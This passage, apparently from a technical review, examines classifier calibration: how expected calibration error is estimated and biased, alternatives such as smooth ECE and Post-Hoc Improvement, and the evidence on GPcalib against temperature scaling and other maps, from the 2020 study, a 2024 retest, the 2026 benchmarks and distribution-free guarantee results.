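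Wenger and colleagues probably did not intend this variant, and the most natural explanation is a misprint. They say they follow the estimate of Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, and do not mention changing the weights. The printed formula also fails for p = 2. If all 100 bins have a gap of 0.1, the answer should be 0.1, but the formula gives 0.01 because it divides by B after taking the root.

The documentation of pycalib's *expected_calibration_error* describes the binning but not the averaging. The code signature confirms 100 bins as the default, although the description underneath gives 15. The documentation places the bins between 1/K and 1, because the largest of K probabilities can't be smaller than 1/K, while the supplement places them between 0 and 1.

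The published results suggest fairly clearly that the bins were weighted. AdaBoost, the boosting model on the MNIST digits, has a reported ECE of 0.612 before calibration. If the code had divided by all 100 bins and counted the empty ones as zero, AdaBoost's predictions would have to fill most of the bins, with an average gap above 0.6. AdaBoost would then have to be nearly always right at low confidence and nearly always wrong at high confidence, which is absurd for a working classifier.

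An unweighted average over only the occupied bins could produce 0.612, but it doesn't fit the ImageNet results. With 10,000 images and nearly all of 100 bins occupied, noise alone would raise such an average to about 0.03 however the images were distributed. In the example with 6,000 predictions above 0.99, it would be 0.047, because the other bins hold only about 50 predictions each. GPcalib's lowest reported value on ImageNet is 0.025, lower than either figure. Weighting the bins can explain both this value and AdaBoost's, so the code very probably used weights even though the formula omits them.

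### Smooth and variational estimates

A small change in the predictions can change a binned ECE considerably. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.799 and are right 75% of the time, and the rest have confidence 0.801 and are right 85% of the time. With a bin edge at 0.8, the ECE is 0.049. If every confidence rises by 0.002, all predictions fall in the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.002.

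Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, replaces the bins with a kernel. Write cᵢ for the confidence of prediction i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. At every confidence level t, a smooth estimate computes a local average of the errors,

s(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ w(t − cᵢ) · (cᵢ − rᵢ),

where w is a bell-shaped curve with area 1 that gives most weight to predictions near t. The estimated error is the area under |s(t)|. Because no prediction ever crosses an edge, small changes in confidence have small effects. In the example, a bell curve much wider than 0.002 gives an error close to 0 both times.

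The width of the bell curve has the same effect as the bin width. A wide curve hides nearby gaps of opposite sign, and a narrow one counts noise as error, so smoothing removes the arbitrary bin edges but not the trade-off. Berta and colleagues consider smooth estimates more robust than binned ones, but did not use them in their 2026 benchmark because they required too much computation at that scale and might in turn favour smooth calibration maps. They add that smooth estimates are often difficult to extend to full calibration with many classes.

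Variational estimators turn the measurement into an optimisation problem. For ECE, the starting point is the identity

ECE = max over h of E[h(C) · (C − R)],

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h can be any function of the confidence C with values between −1 and 1. The best h is +1 wherever the classifier is overconfident and −1 wherever it is underconfident, which turns every gap into a positive number. An estimator can learn h on one part of the test data and compute the average on the other part. Berta, Braun and colleagues proposed a variational estimator in 2026 for the whole family of errors with different powers p.

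The identity also explains why the binned estimate is biased upward. Binning in effect chooses the sign of h separately in each bin, using the same data used to compute the average, so chance deviations always count as positive. If h is learned on separate data, a wrong sign lowers the estimate. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with an accuracy near 0.8, the estimate then has an expected value of 0 for any h, and its standard deviation is at most about 0.006 when the average is computed on 5,000 examples. However, a poorly learned h misses real errors, so the estimate may be too low. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for each step, though the two parts can swap roles.

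### Post-Hoc Improvement

Comparing calibration maps for the same classifier is an easier problem than measuring calibration error, and Berta and colleagues argue that it needs no estimate of calibration error at all. They use Post-Hoc Improvement, the fall in a proper score after calibration:

improvement = average score before calibration − average score after calibration

A positive value means the map helped. For the classifier that always predicts 90% and is right 75% of the time, a map that changes 90% to 75% improves the Brier score by 0.0225.

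Because no map can lower the refinement error, any fall in the expected score has to come from better calibration. To see why, write p for the classifier's output, g(p) for the corrected output and Y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. For the Brier score, the refinement error is the average variance of Y among cases with the same output. The law of total variance then gives

refinement error after = refinement error before + average variance of P(Y = 1 | p) among cases with the same g(p).

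The added term is never negative. It is zero if g gives different outputs to different inputs, or merges only inputs with the same observed frequency. The same result holds for other proper scores and for many classes.

A small example shows why Post-Hoc Improvement is a better basis for comparison than ECE. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.6 for the rest, and the event occurs in 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. A map that returns 0.7 for every case is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all cases are positive:

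| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.005 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| After, always 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| After, 0.6 changed to 0.5 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0 |

Both maps have an average gap of zero. Post-Hoc Improvement is −0.035 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so it penalises the first map for removing the distinction between the two groups.

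Post-Hoc Improvement is also easier to estimate because it is an average over the test examples, without bins or absolute values. In the example with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, 10,000 test examples give a standard error of about 0.0013 for the improvement of 0.0225. Small gaps are harder to detect because the Brier score squares them. Removing a gap of 0.02 at an accuracy of 0.8 improves the score by 0.0004, with a standard error of about 0.00016.

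Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure because a single confident mistake can make the log loss infinite. They also report the change in ECE with 15 bins as a diagnostic, but don't use it to rank the methods.

Post-Hoc Improvement does not show how much miscalibration remains. An improvement of 0.005 could be the entire calibration error or a tenth of it, since the refinement error of the original classifier is unknown. It also counts improvements in the probabilities of all classes, so a method that targets only top-label calibration may rank lower than it would on a measure of top-label calibration alone. Checking whether a stated 90% can be trusted still requires estimating the calibration error itself.

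## What the experiments show

Most of the direct evidence on GPcalib comes from the 2020 paper and a later retest that did not reproduce GPcalib's advantage over temperature scaling. Larger benchmarks compare non-parametric maps with fixed formulas more broadly, but the largest one does not include GPcalib.

### The original experiments

Wenger and colleagues compared GPcalib with temperature scaling and four binary methods: Platt scaling, isotonic regression, BBQ and beta calibration. Beta calibration is a formula from 2017 for classifiers that output probabilities. It changes the odds of the positive class to

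q / (1 − q) = e^c · p^a / (1 − p)^b,

where a, b and c come from the calibration set. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, nothing changes. If a and b differ, probabilities near 0 and near 1 get corrections of different strength. For problems with more than two classes, the four binary methods ran one-vs-all.

The two binary data sets were KITTI, which contains street scenes recorded as 3D point clouds, and PCam, which contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue with and without metastases. On these and the MNIST digits, the study calibrated five classifiers: the boosting models AdaBoost and XGBoost, two kinds of decision forest and a one-layer neural network. It also used 5 pre-trained image networks for CIFAR-100 and 13 for ImageNet.

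Each result is an average over ten runs with different random splits of the data, always with 1,000 calibration examples and 8,000 to 10,000 test examples. The pre-trained networks stayed the same in every run, so the spread between runs reflects the choice of images and not differences in training. Four of the ECE results show the range:

| Data set | Classifier | Before calibration | Temperature scaling | GPcalib |
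|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AdaBoost | 0.612 | 0.157 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-BC-190 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A-Large | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-201 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.037 |

AdaBoost is the most dramatic case and an unusual one. It was right 73% of the time, so its ECE of 0.612 must come mostly from underconfidence. Its average confidence was probably about 0.12, so it spread its probability almost evenly over the ten digits. Only GPcalib corrected this well. The next best method, isotonic regression, left an ECE of 0.132. Temperature scaling used probabilities here instead of logits, which puts it at a disadvantage with some classifiers. This probably mattered little for AdaBoost, because the logarithm is nearly linear over such a narrow range of probabilities.

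For each of the other four MNIST classifiers, some other method had a lower ECE than GPcalib, though the difference was at most 0.0005 for XGBoost and one of the forests.

The results for the larger image networks are more informative. On CIFAR-100, GPcalib had the lowest ECE for four of the five networks, between 0.024 and 0.028, compared with 0.038 to 0.047 for temperature scaling. The two methods tied on the fifth, AlexNet. On ImageNet, GPcalib had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for 9 of the 13 networks.

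GPcalib's lead on ImageNet comes from the newer and more accurate networks. For the seven networks with an accuracy above 79%, its ECE was lower by 0.009 to 0.026. For the six less accurate networks, the two methods were within 0.005 of each other, about as much as the results varied between splits.

Three of those seven, including NASNet-A-Large, were underconfident. In the reliability diagrams for another of the three, PNASNet-5-Large, temperature scaling sharpened the less confident predictions too much, while GPcalib raised confidence without overshooting on those predictions. For two other networks, temperature scaling increased the ECE, which rose from 0.032 to 0.046 for InceptionV4. This can happen because temperature scaling chooses T to minimise the log loss over all 1,000 classes, and that T need not be the best one for the top label.

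Measurement noise probably does not explain the advantage. Chance error alone can produce an estimated ECE of about 0.02 here, so differences such as 0.034 against 0.036 are not meaningful, but temperature scaling's errors of about 0.05 on the accurate networks are well above that level. Because chance error raises small ECEs more than large ones, the true advantage on these networks may be larger than the published one.

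A more serious limitation is that the comparison reports only ECE and accuracy. Without a proper scoring rule, it does not show whether GPcalib improved the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one. All the results also use the same calibration-set size, so they don't show how many examples GPcalib needs before it outperforms temperature scaling.

### Why the one-vs-all maps failed

On ImageNet the one-vs-all methods did far more harm than good. For ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, the results were:

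| Calibration map | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.761 | 0.044 |
| One-vs-all Platt scaling | 0.471 | 0.088 |
| One-vs-all isotonic regression | 0.481 | 0.272 |
| One-vs-all beta calibration | 0.479 | 0.225 |
| One-vs-all BBQ | 0.266 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.761 | 0.034 |
| GPcalib | 0.761 | 0.034 |

Classes with no calibration image can account for nearly all of the accuracy lost in the isotonic case. The corrected classifier never predicts these classes, which make up roughly 37% of the total. If it stays as accurate as before on the other 63%, its accuracy falls from 0.761 to 0.63 × 0.761, or 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.52 for NASNet-A-Large, which matches the measured value.

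Platt scaling lost as much accuracy as isotonic regression, although it has only two parameters per class. This loss therefore comes from fitting a separate map for each class to about one image, not from using non-parametric maps as such. GPcalib, which fits one shared function to all the images, changed the accuracy of the ImageNet networks by at most 0.0004.

With 100 classes and about ten calibration images per class, the loss of accuracy was smaller. On the four more accurate CIFAR-100 networks, BBQ lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points but had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, so ranking the two methods by ECE alone would put BBQ first.

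### Binary tasks

With two classes, the simple methods were good enough. On KITTI, isotonic regression gave XGBoost an ECE of 0.011, compared with 0.019 for GPcalib, and it was also ahead on PCam for most classifiers. Wenger and colleagues recommend a simple method for anyone with only binary problems. They add that isotonic regression concentrates the confidences in a few isolated values, and a binned ECE favours such maps, so isotonic regression's true lead may be smaller.

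On KITTI, the one-layer network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015. GPcalib raised this only to 0.016, but temperature scaling raised it to 0.028 and Platt scaling to 0.029. Temperature scaling again worked on probabilities here, where no choice of T leaves all predictions unchanged. T = 0.4 comes close for some, turning 0.6 into 0.62 and 0.9 into 0.88, but it turns 1 into 0.92. GPcalib's prior mean avoids this problem.

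The one-layer network on PCam was right only 59% of the time, though its average confidence was roughly 80%. Isotonic regression raised its accuracy to 65%, and beta calibration and BBQ did about as well. A calibration map can raise accuracy when the classifier ranks cases reasonably well but puts the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. If only half of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.8 are positive, isotonic regression can map 0.8 to 0.5, and every case with a prediction between 0.5 and 0.8 then changes from positive to negative.

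With two classes and probabilities as inputs, GPcalib always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot move the decision boundary. This explains why accuracy did not improve, but not why it fell slightly, to 58%. GPcalib changes a two-class prediction only if g is lower at the larger probability than at the smaller one, so the fitted g must have decreased somewhere. Random error from averaging over draws did not cause the drop, since using the mean of g alone gave the same 58%.

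### The retest

Fujisawa and Futami repeated part of the comparison in 2024, with three classifiers on MNIST and the same five types of network on CIFAR-100. They set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of calibration examples, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 examples. The table shows the ECEs. The column "Gaussian process" is their version of GPcalib, and "PAC-Bayes" is their modification of it.

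| Data set | Classifier | Before calibration | Gaussian process | PAC-Bayes | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | XGBoost | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| MNIST | One-layer network | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
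| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 (8x64) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 (16x64) | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-BC-190 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.022 |

Temperature scaling clearly beat the Gaussian process on five of the eight classifiers, and the other three differences were small. This contradicts the 2020 results, in which GPcalib did much better on most of the CIFAR-100 networks. Fujisawa and Futami suggest that the number of bins may explain the difference. By their analysis, the 100 bins used in the 2020 study would suit about a million test examples, and with 10,000 or fewer the estimates could be badly biased.

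That explanation cannot account for the largest discrepancy. In 2020, GPcalib reduced AlexNet's ECE from 0.275 to 0.037, but in the retest the Gaussian process left it at 0.255. Merging 100 bins into 10 never raises the ECE, so corrected probabilities with an ECE of 0.037 in 100 bins would have an ECE of at most 0.037 in 10. The two studies must therefore have produced different corrected probabilities.

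The retest's Gaussian process changed the ECE of the five CIFAR-100 networks by no more than 0.0002. The most plausible explanation is that the fitted function stayed close to its prior mean, which would leave the networks' own probabilities almost unchanged. The optimiser may have stopped too early, or some other detail of the setup may have differed. The MNIST comparison was also not an exact repetition, because the classifiers were different. XGBoost, for example, was 98% accurate in the retest and 93% accurate in 2020.

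So the retest is weak evidence against GPcalib as Wenger and colleagues implemented it, but it does show a practical weakness. A second research group fitted a similar model and got almost no correction on five networks, one of them severely overconfident. Temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, corrected that network in both studies.

### Changing the objective

The modification by Fujisawa and Futami, PAC-Bayes recalibration, keeps the Gaussian process and changes what the fit minimises. GPcalib's objective, divided by the number n of calibration examples and with its sign reversed, is

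average log loss + KL / n,

where KL is the penalty for moving away from the prior and the average also runs over functions drawn from the approximate posterior. The new objective is

average (log loss + squared error) + α · KL / n.

The squared error is the Brier score summed over all classes. It replaces the ECE, which an optimiser cannot minimise with gradients because predictions jump between bins. The square of the ECE is never larger than the Brier score, so a low Brier score limits the ECE. A second version drops the log loss, leaving only the squared error and the penalty.

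The factor α controls how strongly the prior constrains the fit. In an earlier example, GPcalib's fixed penalty for a zigzag in g was about 18 units of log-likelihood. With α = 0.1 the penalty drops to about 1.8, so much weaker evidence is enough to produce the same zigzag. The search for the best α covered eight values from 0 to 1.

The idea comes from a bound in which the KL term limits how much the ECE can differ between the calibration set and new data. To test the connection, Fujisawa and Futami varied α and compared the KL term with the measured difference in ECE. The two were somewhat correlated, but the results were noisy. Fujisawa and Futami attribute the noise to the slow convergence of the ECE estimate.

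The new objective helped most on the MNIST random forest, where the ECE fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and on the WideResNet and the two ResNeXt networks. It did not help on AlexNet and barely helped on DenseNet. The search included α = 0, which removes the penalty, so the penalty probably wasn't what limited the Gaussian process on AlexNet. The modified method did better than temperature scaling in four comparisons and worse in four. It also had one more setting to tune than the ordinary Gaussian process.

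The two studies agree more closely on the two ResNeXt networks than their overall conclusions suggest. Temperature scaling barely helped in the 2020 study and didn't help at all in the retest, while a more flexible map achieved ECEs of 0.025 to 0.027 in the 2020 study and 0.031 to 0.032 in the retest. The flexible map's lead over temperature scaling in the retest was only slightly larger than the variation between runs, so the evidence is suggestive at most. It is consistent with these networks having an error that no single temperature can describe. Fujisawa and Futami conclude that no Gaussian-process method consistently beats temperature scaling and that the right choice depends on the data and the classifier.

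### Looking inside the network

GPcalib uses only the class scores, so it gives two images with the same scores the same probabilities, even if the network is much less reliable on one of them. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) argue that a single correction of this kind treats the network as a black box and doesn't account for where in the network the overconfidence arises.

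Their method, SAL-GP, gives each layer of the network its own Gaussian process. It first condenses a layer's output by taking the maximum or the average over all feature channels at each position in the image. A kernel for that layer then measures how similar two images look at that stage of processing, and similar images get similar corrections. A shared kernel structure links the layers. Fully modeling the dependence between them would take too much computation for large data sets, so Lee and Kim instead add up the layers' contributions.

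SAL-GP uses more than the classifier's outputs, so it could in principle separate reliable from unreliable predictions that have identical scores. This would lower the refinement error, which no other map discussed so far can do. But SAL-GP works only when the user can read the network's internal values, and it has to learn from inputs with many dimensions instead of one.

Lee and Kim chose their baseline by testing older methods on MSTAR, a collection of 3,671 radar images of military vehicles. The training and test images show the targets from different angles, and some of the networks were trained on as little as 10% of the training data. Temperature scaling improved calibration most consistently, while isotonic regression and BBQ helped little or made it worse. BBQ was also very sensitive to its prior. With 10% of the data, changing one prior parameter from 1 to 0.1 reduced its ECE from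 0.300 to 0.062.

This sensitivity is a concern for Bayesian calibration in general, including GPcalib. When there are few examples, the prior strongly affects the result, and a standard prior such as BBQ's uniform prior may be a bad choice.

### A benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments

CalArena, the 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues, is the broadest test so far of whether flexible maps do better than fixed formulas. An experiment in this benchmark is one trained classifier on one data set, with stored predictions for calibration and testing:

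| Source of the predictions | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Older models on tabular data | 832 | 520 |
| Newer models on tabular data | 314 | 84 |
| Image networks, without ImageNet | 13 | 20 |
| Image networks on ImageNet | – | 8 |

The older tabular models include logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and the newer ones include foundation models such as TabPFN, which are trained in advance on many tables. Only 41 of the 1,791 experiments involve images, the kind of data on which GPcalib did best.

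The main result for each method is its win rate, the share of other methods that it beats in an experiment, as measured by Post-Hoc Improvement in the Brier score. A win rate of 0.7 means that the method beats 70% of the others on average, but it doesn't show by how much. The comparison includes the uncalibrated classifier, so it also shows whether calibration is worth doing at all.

The benchmark omits GPcalib because the available implementation is deprecated, and none of the methods tested uses a Gaussian process. It therefore cannot confirm or refute the 2020 results and can only show which properties successful maps share.

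#### Two classes

The best methods on binary tasks, averaged over the three groups of data, were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration. Quadratic scaling extends Platt scaling by a squared term:

corrected log-odds = γs² + αs + β,

where s stands for the classifier's own log-odds. All three are fixed formulas with two or three parameters. Spline calibration, a non-parametric method, came fourth.

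Calibration helped much more on the image networks than on the older tabular models. On the tabular models, the best methods had a win rate of about 0.6 and the uncalibrated classifier about 0.5, so no method improved the predictions consistently. On the image networks, the best method had a win rate above 0.8 and the uncalibrated classifier below 0.2.

These results do not favour GPcalib for binary problems. All three leading formulas can include a constant, and quadratic scaling also has a squared term. GPcalib's map can include neither a constant nor a squared term when its inputs are probabilities, as they are for every method in the benchmark.

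#### More than two classes

Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate on multi-class tasks. It computes

softmax(Wz + b),

where z contains the logarithms of the classifier's K probabilities, W is a K × K matrix and b contains one constant per class.

These parameters can correct errors that one shared function cannot. The constants in b remove a bias towards a particular class, and the off-diagonal entries of W let one class's score change the odds between two others.

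Ordinary matrix scaling has the same K(K + 1) parameters, but it hardly improved on temperature scaling. Dirichlet calibration, which also fits a full matrix and penalises its off-diagonal entries and constants, did no better. Structured matrix scaling applies separate penalties to the constants, the diagonal and the off-diagonal entries, and sets their strength according to the number of classes and calibration examples. With few examples per class, these penalties can keep the map close to a simple one. Structured matrix scaling reached a win rate of nearly 0.95 on the image networks.

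The four people who built the benchmark also invented structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, the methods that came first in its two main rankings. They have published the data and code, so others can check the result, but an independent comparison would make it more convincing.

Structured matrix scaling did not run on ImageNet, where it would need about a million parameters. The winner there was ensemble temperature scaling, with a win rate of almost 1. It mixes three predictions,

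w₁ · (temperature-scaled probability) + w₂ · (original probability) + w₃ / K,

with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The temperature and two of the weights are free, so it has three parameters. Because it beat ordinary temperature scaling so consistently, a single temperature seems to leave some of the error on ImageNet uncorrected. That agrees with the 2020 study. But it also shows that a user may not need an unknown function to fix the problem, since two more numbers already helped. With only eight networks, the ImageNet ranking is less certain than the others.

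#### The best non-parametric method

Spline calibration, which Brian Lucena proposed in 2018, came fourth in the multi-class ranking as well as the binary one. It looks for a smooth function S from the classifier's probability to the corrected one, and it minimises

loss on the calibration set + λ ∫ S″(x)² dx.

The second derivative S″ measures how sharply the curve bends. A straight line has zero penalty, including the line S(p) = p, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Doubling the number of waves in a curve of the same height multiplies the penalty by 16, so the fitted curve oscillates rapidly only if the data strongly support it.

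Spline calibration is probably the method in the benchmark most similar to GPcalib. For a squared loss, a smoothing spline is the posterior mean of a particular Gaussian process, so the spline's penalty plays the same role as GPcalib's prior. Unlike GPcalib, spline calibration works one-vs-all, with a separate curve for each class.

The separate curves work well with few classes. Spline calibration was among the top three methods on the newer tabular models, where most data sets have few classes. On the older tabular models, it beat structured matrix scaling more often than not with three classes, but fell behind as Berta and colleagues added data sets with four, five and six. On the image networks, whose data sets include CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was far behind the methods that treat all classes together. A shared curve like GPcalib's might avoid that decline, but nobody has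 tested GPcalib in this setting.

#### Smoothness and restraint

The binned methods did poorly. BBQ and both kinds of histogram binning made the older tabular models worse, in both binary and multiclass tasks. Standard isotonic regression also did worse than centered isotonic regression, its version without steps. But the binned methods ranked well on ECE with 15 bins, and many earlier studies used ECE as their main measure.

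Flexibility without suitable restrictions did not help either. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are general-purpose learners that can be used as calibration maps, predicting the true class from the classifier's probabilities. In most comparisons they did worse than dedicated calibration methods, even though they could use part of the calibration data to decide when to stop training. On the binary tasks with older tabular models, Berta and colleagues then limited CatBoost's trees to a depth of three and required the corrected probability to rise with the original one. Each restriction improved the results, and combining them worked best.

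Wenger and colleagues suggested the second restriction for future versions of GPcalib. Their method already has the smoothness and adaptive penalty that the better flexible maps share, so it is reasonable to expect it to rank decently on multi-class tasks. This is still a guess until someone updates the software and runs it.

### A second test on tabular data

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibration methods on binary tasks from TabArena, the same collection that supplied CalArena's newer tabular models. They used 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes to foundation models. The table gives the average relative change in two proper scores and, for the log loss, how often the method brought an improvement:

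| Method | Log loss | Log loss improved in | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63% of cases | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% of cases | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% of cases | less than for isotonic regression |
| Isotonic regression | slightly higher | – | −3.7% |

The fifth method, Pearsonify, made the log loss considerably worse. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but raised the log loss slightly, as one would expect from a map that can output 0 or 1 based on very few examples.

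Results from both benchmarks support beta calibration for binary tasks, but the results for Venn-Abers predictors differ. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Venn-Abers predictors gave the largest average improvement, but in CalArena they barely beat the uncalibrated classifier on tabular data.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies summarise their results. An average percentage gives a lot of weight to a few very large improvements, while a win rate counts each experiment equally, however large the difference. If calibration reduces one classifier's log loss by 75% and raises that of three others by 5%, the average is a 15% improvement, although three out of four got worse. This happened to some extent with Platt scaling, which lowered the average log loss by 9.8% but improved only half of the cases.

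The results also depend on the choice of classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier outputs a probability of 0 when none of the neighbours is positive, and a single positive case among these predictions has a very large log loss. A method that raises these zero probabilities, as Venn-Abers does, can greatly improve the log loss through that change alone. CalArena, by contrast, uses only highly competitive models from TabArena, and its main score, the Brier score, cannot become infinite.

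The studies also differ in whether their comparisons include the effect of setting aside training data for calibration. CalArena compares maps for a classifier that is already trained. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration examples out of the training data, so their calibrated classifiers learned from less data than the uncalibrated ones. They point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a change in performance comes from the map or from the smaller training set.

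Three of the strongest models, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, ranked better on log loss when trained on the full training set without calibration than in any of their calibrated versions. TabPFN, which was about as strong, ranked better with beta calibration. A good tabular model may therefore benefit more from 1,000 labelled examples as training data than as a calibration set, but this has to be tested on separate data.

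## What can and cannot be guaranteed

GPcalib has no guarantee that limits its error on new data before testing. Experiments show only how a calibration map performed on particular data sets. Wenger and colleagues prove a theorem about calibration error, but it applies to any classifier and gives a lower bound on the error, not an upper bound.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The theorem uses two averages. Overconfidence o is the mean confidence among wrong predictions, and underconfidence u is the mean of 1 minus the confidence among right ones:

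o = E[C | Ŷ ≠ Y], u = E[1 − C | Ŷ = Y]

The theorem relates them to the calibration error:

| o · P(wrong) − u · P(right) | ≤ ECE

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. Its average confidence is 0.7 when it is wrong, so o = 0.7, and 0.9 when it is right, so u = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Multiplying o by the error rate gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and multiplying u by the accuracy gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The ECE is at least the difference between these products, 0.06. The classifier's overall average confidence is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is also 0.06 above its accuracy.

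The two numbers always agree, and this is the main step of the proof. Splitting the average confidence into wrong and right predictions gives

E[C] = o · P(wrong) + (1 − u) · P(right).

Subtracting the accuracy P(right) from both sides leaves

E[C] − P(right) = o · P(wrong) − u · P(right).

The left side is the signed average gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so it is never smaller than the absolute value of that average. ECE_p with p above 1 is never smaller than ECE, so the bound holds for it too.

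Estimating this lower bound requires only the average confidence and the accuracy, without any bins. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.004. But the bound equals the binned ECE with a single bin, so overconfidence on some examples cancels underconfidence on others, and the bound can be zero for a badly calibrated classifier.

The names of the two averages are somewhat misleading, because a perfectly calibrated classifier usually has both overconfidence and underconfidence. If it always states 75% and is right 75% of the time, its overconfidence o is 0.75 and its underconfidence u is 0.25. Perfect calibration only requires that o · P(wrong) equal u · P(right), which makes the ratio o/u equal to the odds of being right, here 3 to 1. A classifier that always states 90% with the same accuracy has a ratio of 9 to 1, so it is not calibrated.

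Wenger and colleagues were interested in these averages because of active learning, in which a program selects the examples that people should label, usually those with uncertain predictions. If a classifier has high underconfidence, the program requests labels that would barely improve it. In a small experiment on the KITTI street scenes, they trained two Mondrian forests, a type of decision forest that can learn from a stream of examples. They set aside 250 labelled examples to calibrate one of the forests with GPcalib at regular intervals. This forest was less accurate at first because it had fewer training examples, but it caught up and needed about 10% fewer labels overall. They present this as a motivating example and leave open when to calibrate and with how many examples.

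The theorem can be used to detect miscalibration but not to rule it out. A guarantee for GPcalib would need an upper bound on the error that remains after fitting, which the 2020 paper does not provide.

### Guarantees for every distribution

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied which calibration methods can have an upper bound that holds whatever distribution the data come from. Write h(X) for the corrected probability of the positive class. They call h (ε, α)-calibrated if

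| P(Y = 1 | h(X)) − h(X) | ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, at least 90% of cases get a probability within 0.05 of the true frequency among cases given the same probability.

A calibration method has a distribution-free guarantee if this condition holds for every original classifier and every distribution of the data. The probability then covers the random choice of both the calibration set and the new case. The method is distribution-free asymptotically calibrated if, for some fixed α below 0.5, ε shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows.

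Perfect calibration is not a realistic goal. Gupta and colleagues show that every perfectly calibrated map sorts the cases into groups and gives each case the true frequency of its group. The groups can be as coarse as the whole population or as fine as single inputs. Even with one group, the true frequency has to be estimated from a finite sample. Very fine groups may contain no calibration examples from which to estimate it.

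### Why continuous maps cannot have one

The proof that some methods cannot meet this standard uses two other ways of expressing uncertainty. One is a confidence interval for the true frequency, which any calibration guarantee provides. If h is (ε, α)-calibrated, the interval from h(X) − ε to h(X) + ε contains the true frequency with probability at least 1 − α.

A prediction set is a set of possible labels that contains the actual label with probability at least 1 − α. For a yes-or-no event, it is usually much less informative than a confidence interval for the event's probability. If that probability is 0.5, the interval could be a single point, but the prediction set must contain both labels most of the time.

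Without assumptions about the distribution, this difference disappears for continuous scores. Suppose that no two cases ever have exactly the same score, and compare two possible distributions:

- Every label is a fair coin flip, so the true frequency of positives is 0.5 at every score.
- The score determines the label, but in an extremely irregular way. Cases with a score of 0.71234 are always positive, for instance, and cases with a score of 0.71235 are always negative.

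If no single score has positive probability, a calibration set contains each score at most once. Data in which every label is a coin flip can then look the same as data from an irregular distribution in which each score's label is fixed at 0 or 1. Under the irregular distribution, the true frequency equals the label, so a valid interval has to contain the label. A method that cannot tell the two distributions apart must produce equally wide intervals for the coin flips. Gupta and colleagues, extending a result by Rina Foygel Barber, prove more generally that, under the same condition on scores, every distribution-free confidence interval that contains the true frequency with probability at least 1 − α must also contain the label with probability at least 1 − α.

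For the coin flips, the interval must therefore contain 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and the label with probability at least 1 − α. It contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α, and is then at least 0.5 wide. Its average width is at least

0.5 − α,

however large the calibration set. With α = 0.1 the average width is at least 0.4, so ε cannot fall below 0.2.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that distribution-free asymptotic calibration requires a map with at most countably many distinct outputs, so that several calibration examples can share one output. They conclude that Platt scaling, beta calibration and two-class temperature scaling therefore cannot have this guarantee. These methods use strictly increasing maps, which always give different scores different outputs, so grouping cases by output is the same as grouping them by the original score.

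Temperature scaling may still calibrate well in practice, because the result concerns the worst case. Real classifiers are unlikely to have an accuracy that jumps between 0 and 1 at neighbouring scores. If accuracy changes gradually, examples with similar scores are informative about each other, and a continuous map can work well. But any guarantee for such a map has to assume this kind of gradual change.

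The argument of Gupta and colleagues can also be applied to GPcalib, which they do not discuss. With two classes and an increasing latent function, GPcalib's map is strictly increasing, so the theorem covers it. If the latent function decreases somewhere, different scores can get the same output, so the proof no longer applies directly. However, they conjecture that the result extends to all parametric maps with continuous output. A fitted GPcalib map is continuous and has a fixed number of parameters once the number of inducing points is fixed, so it very likely has the same limitation.

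GPcalib is non-parametric, but it belongs with Platt and temperature scaling here because a distribution-free guarantee depends on discrete output, not on the absence of a fixed formula.

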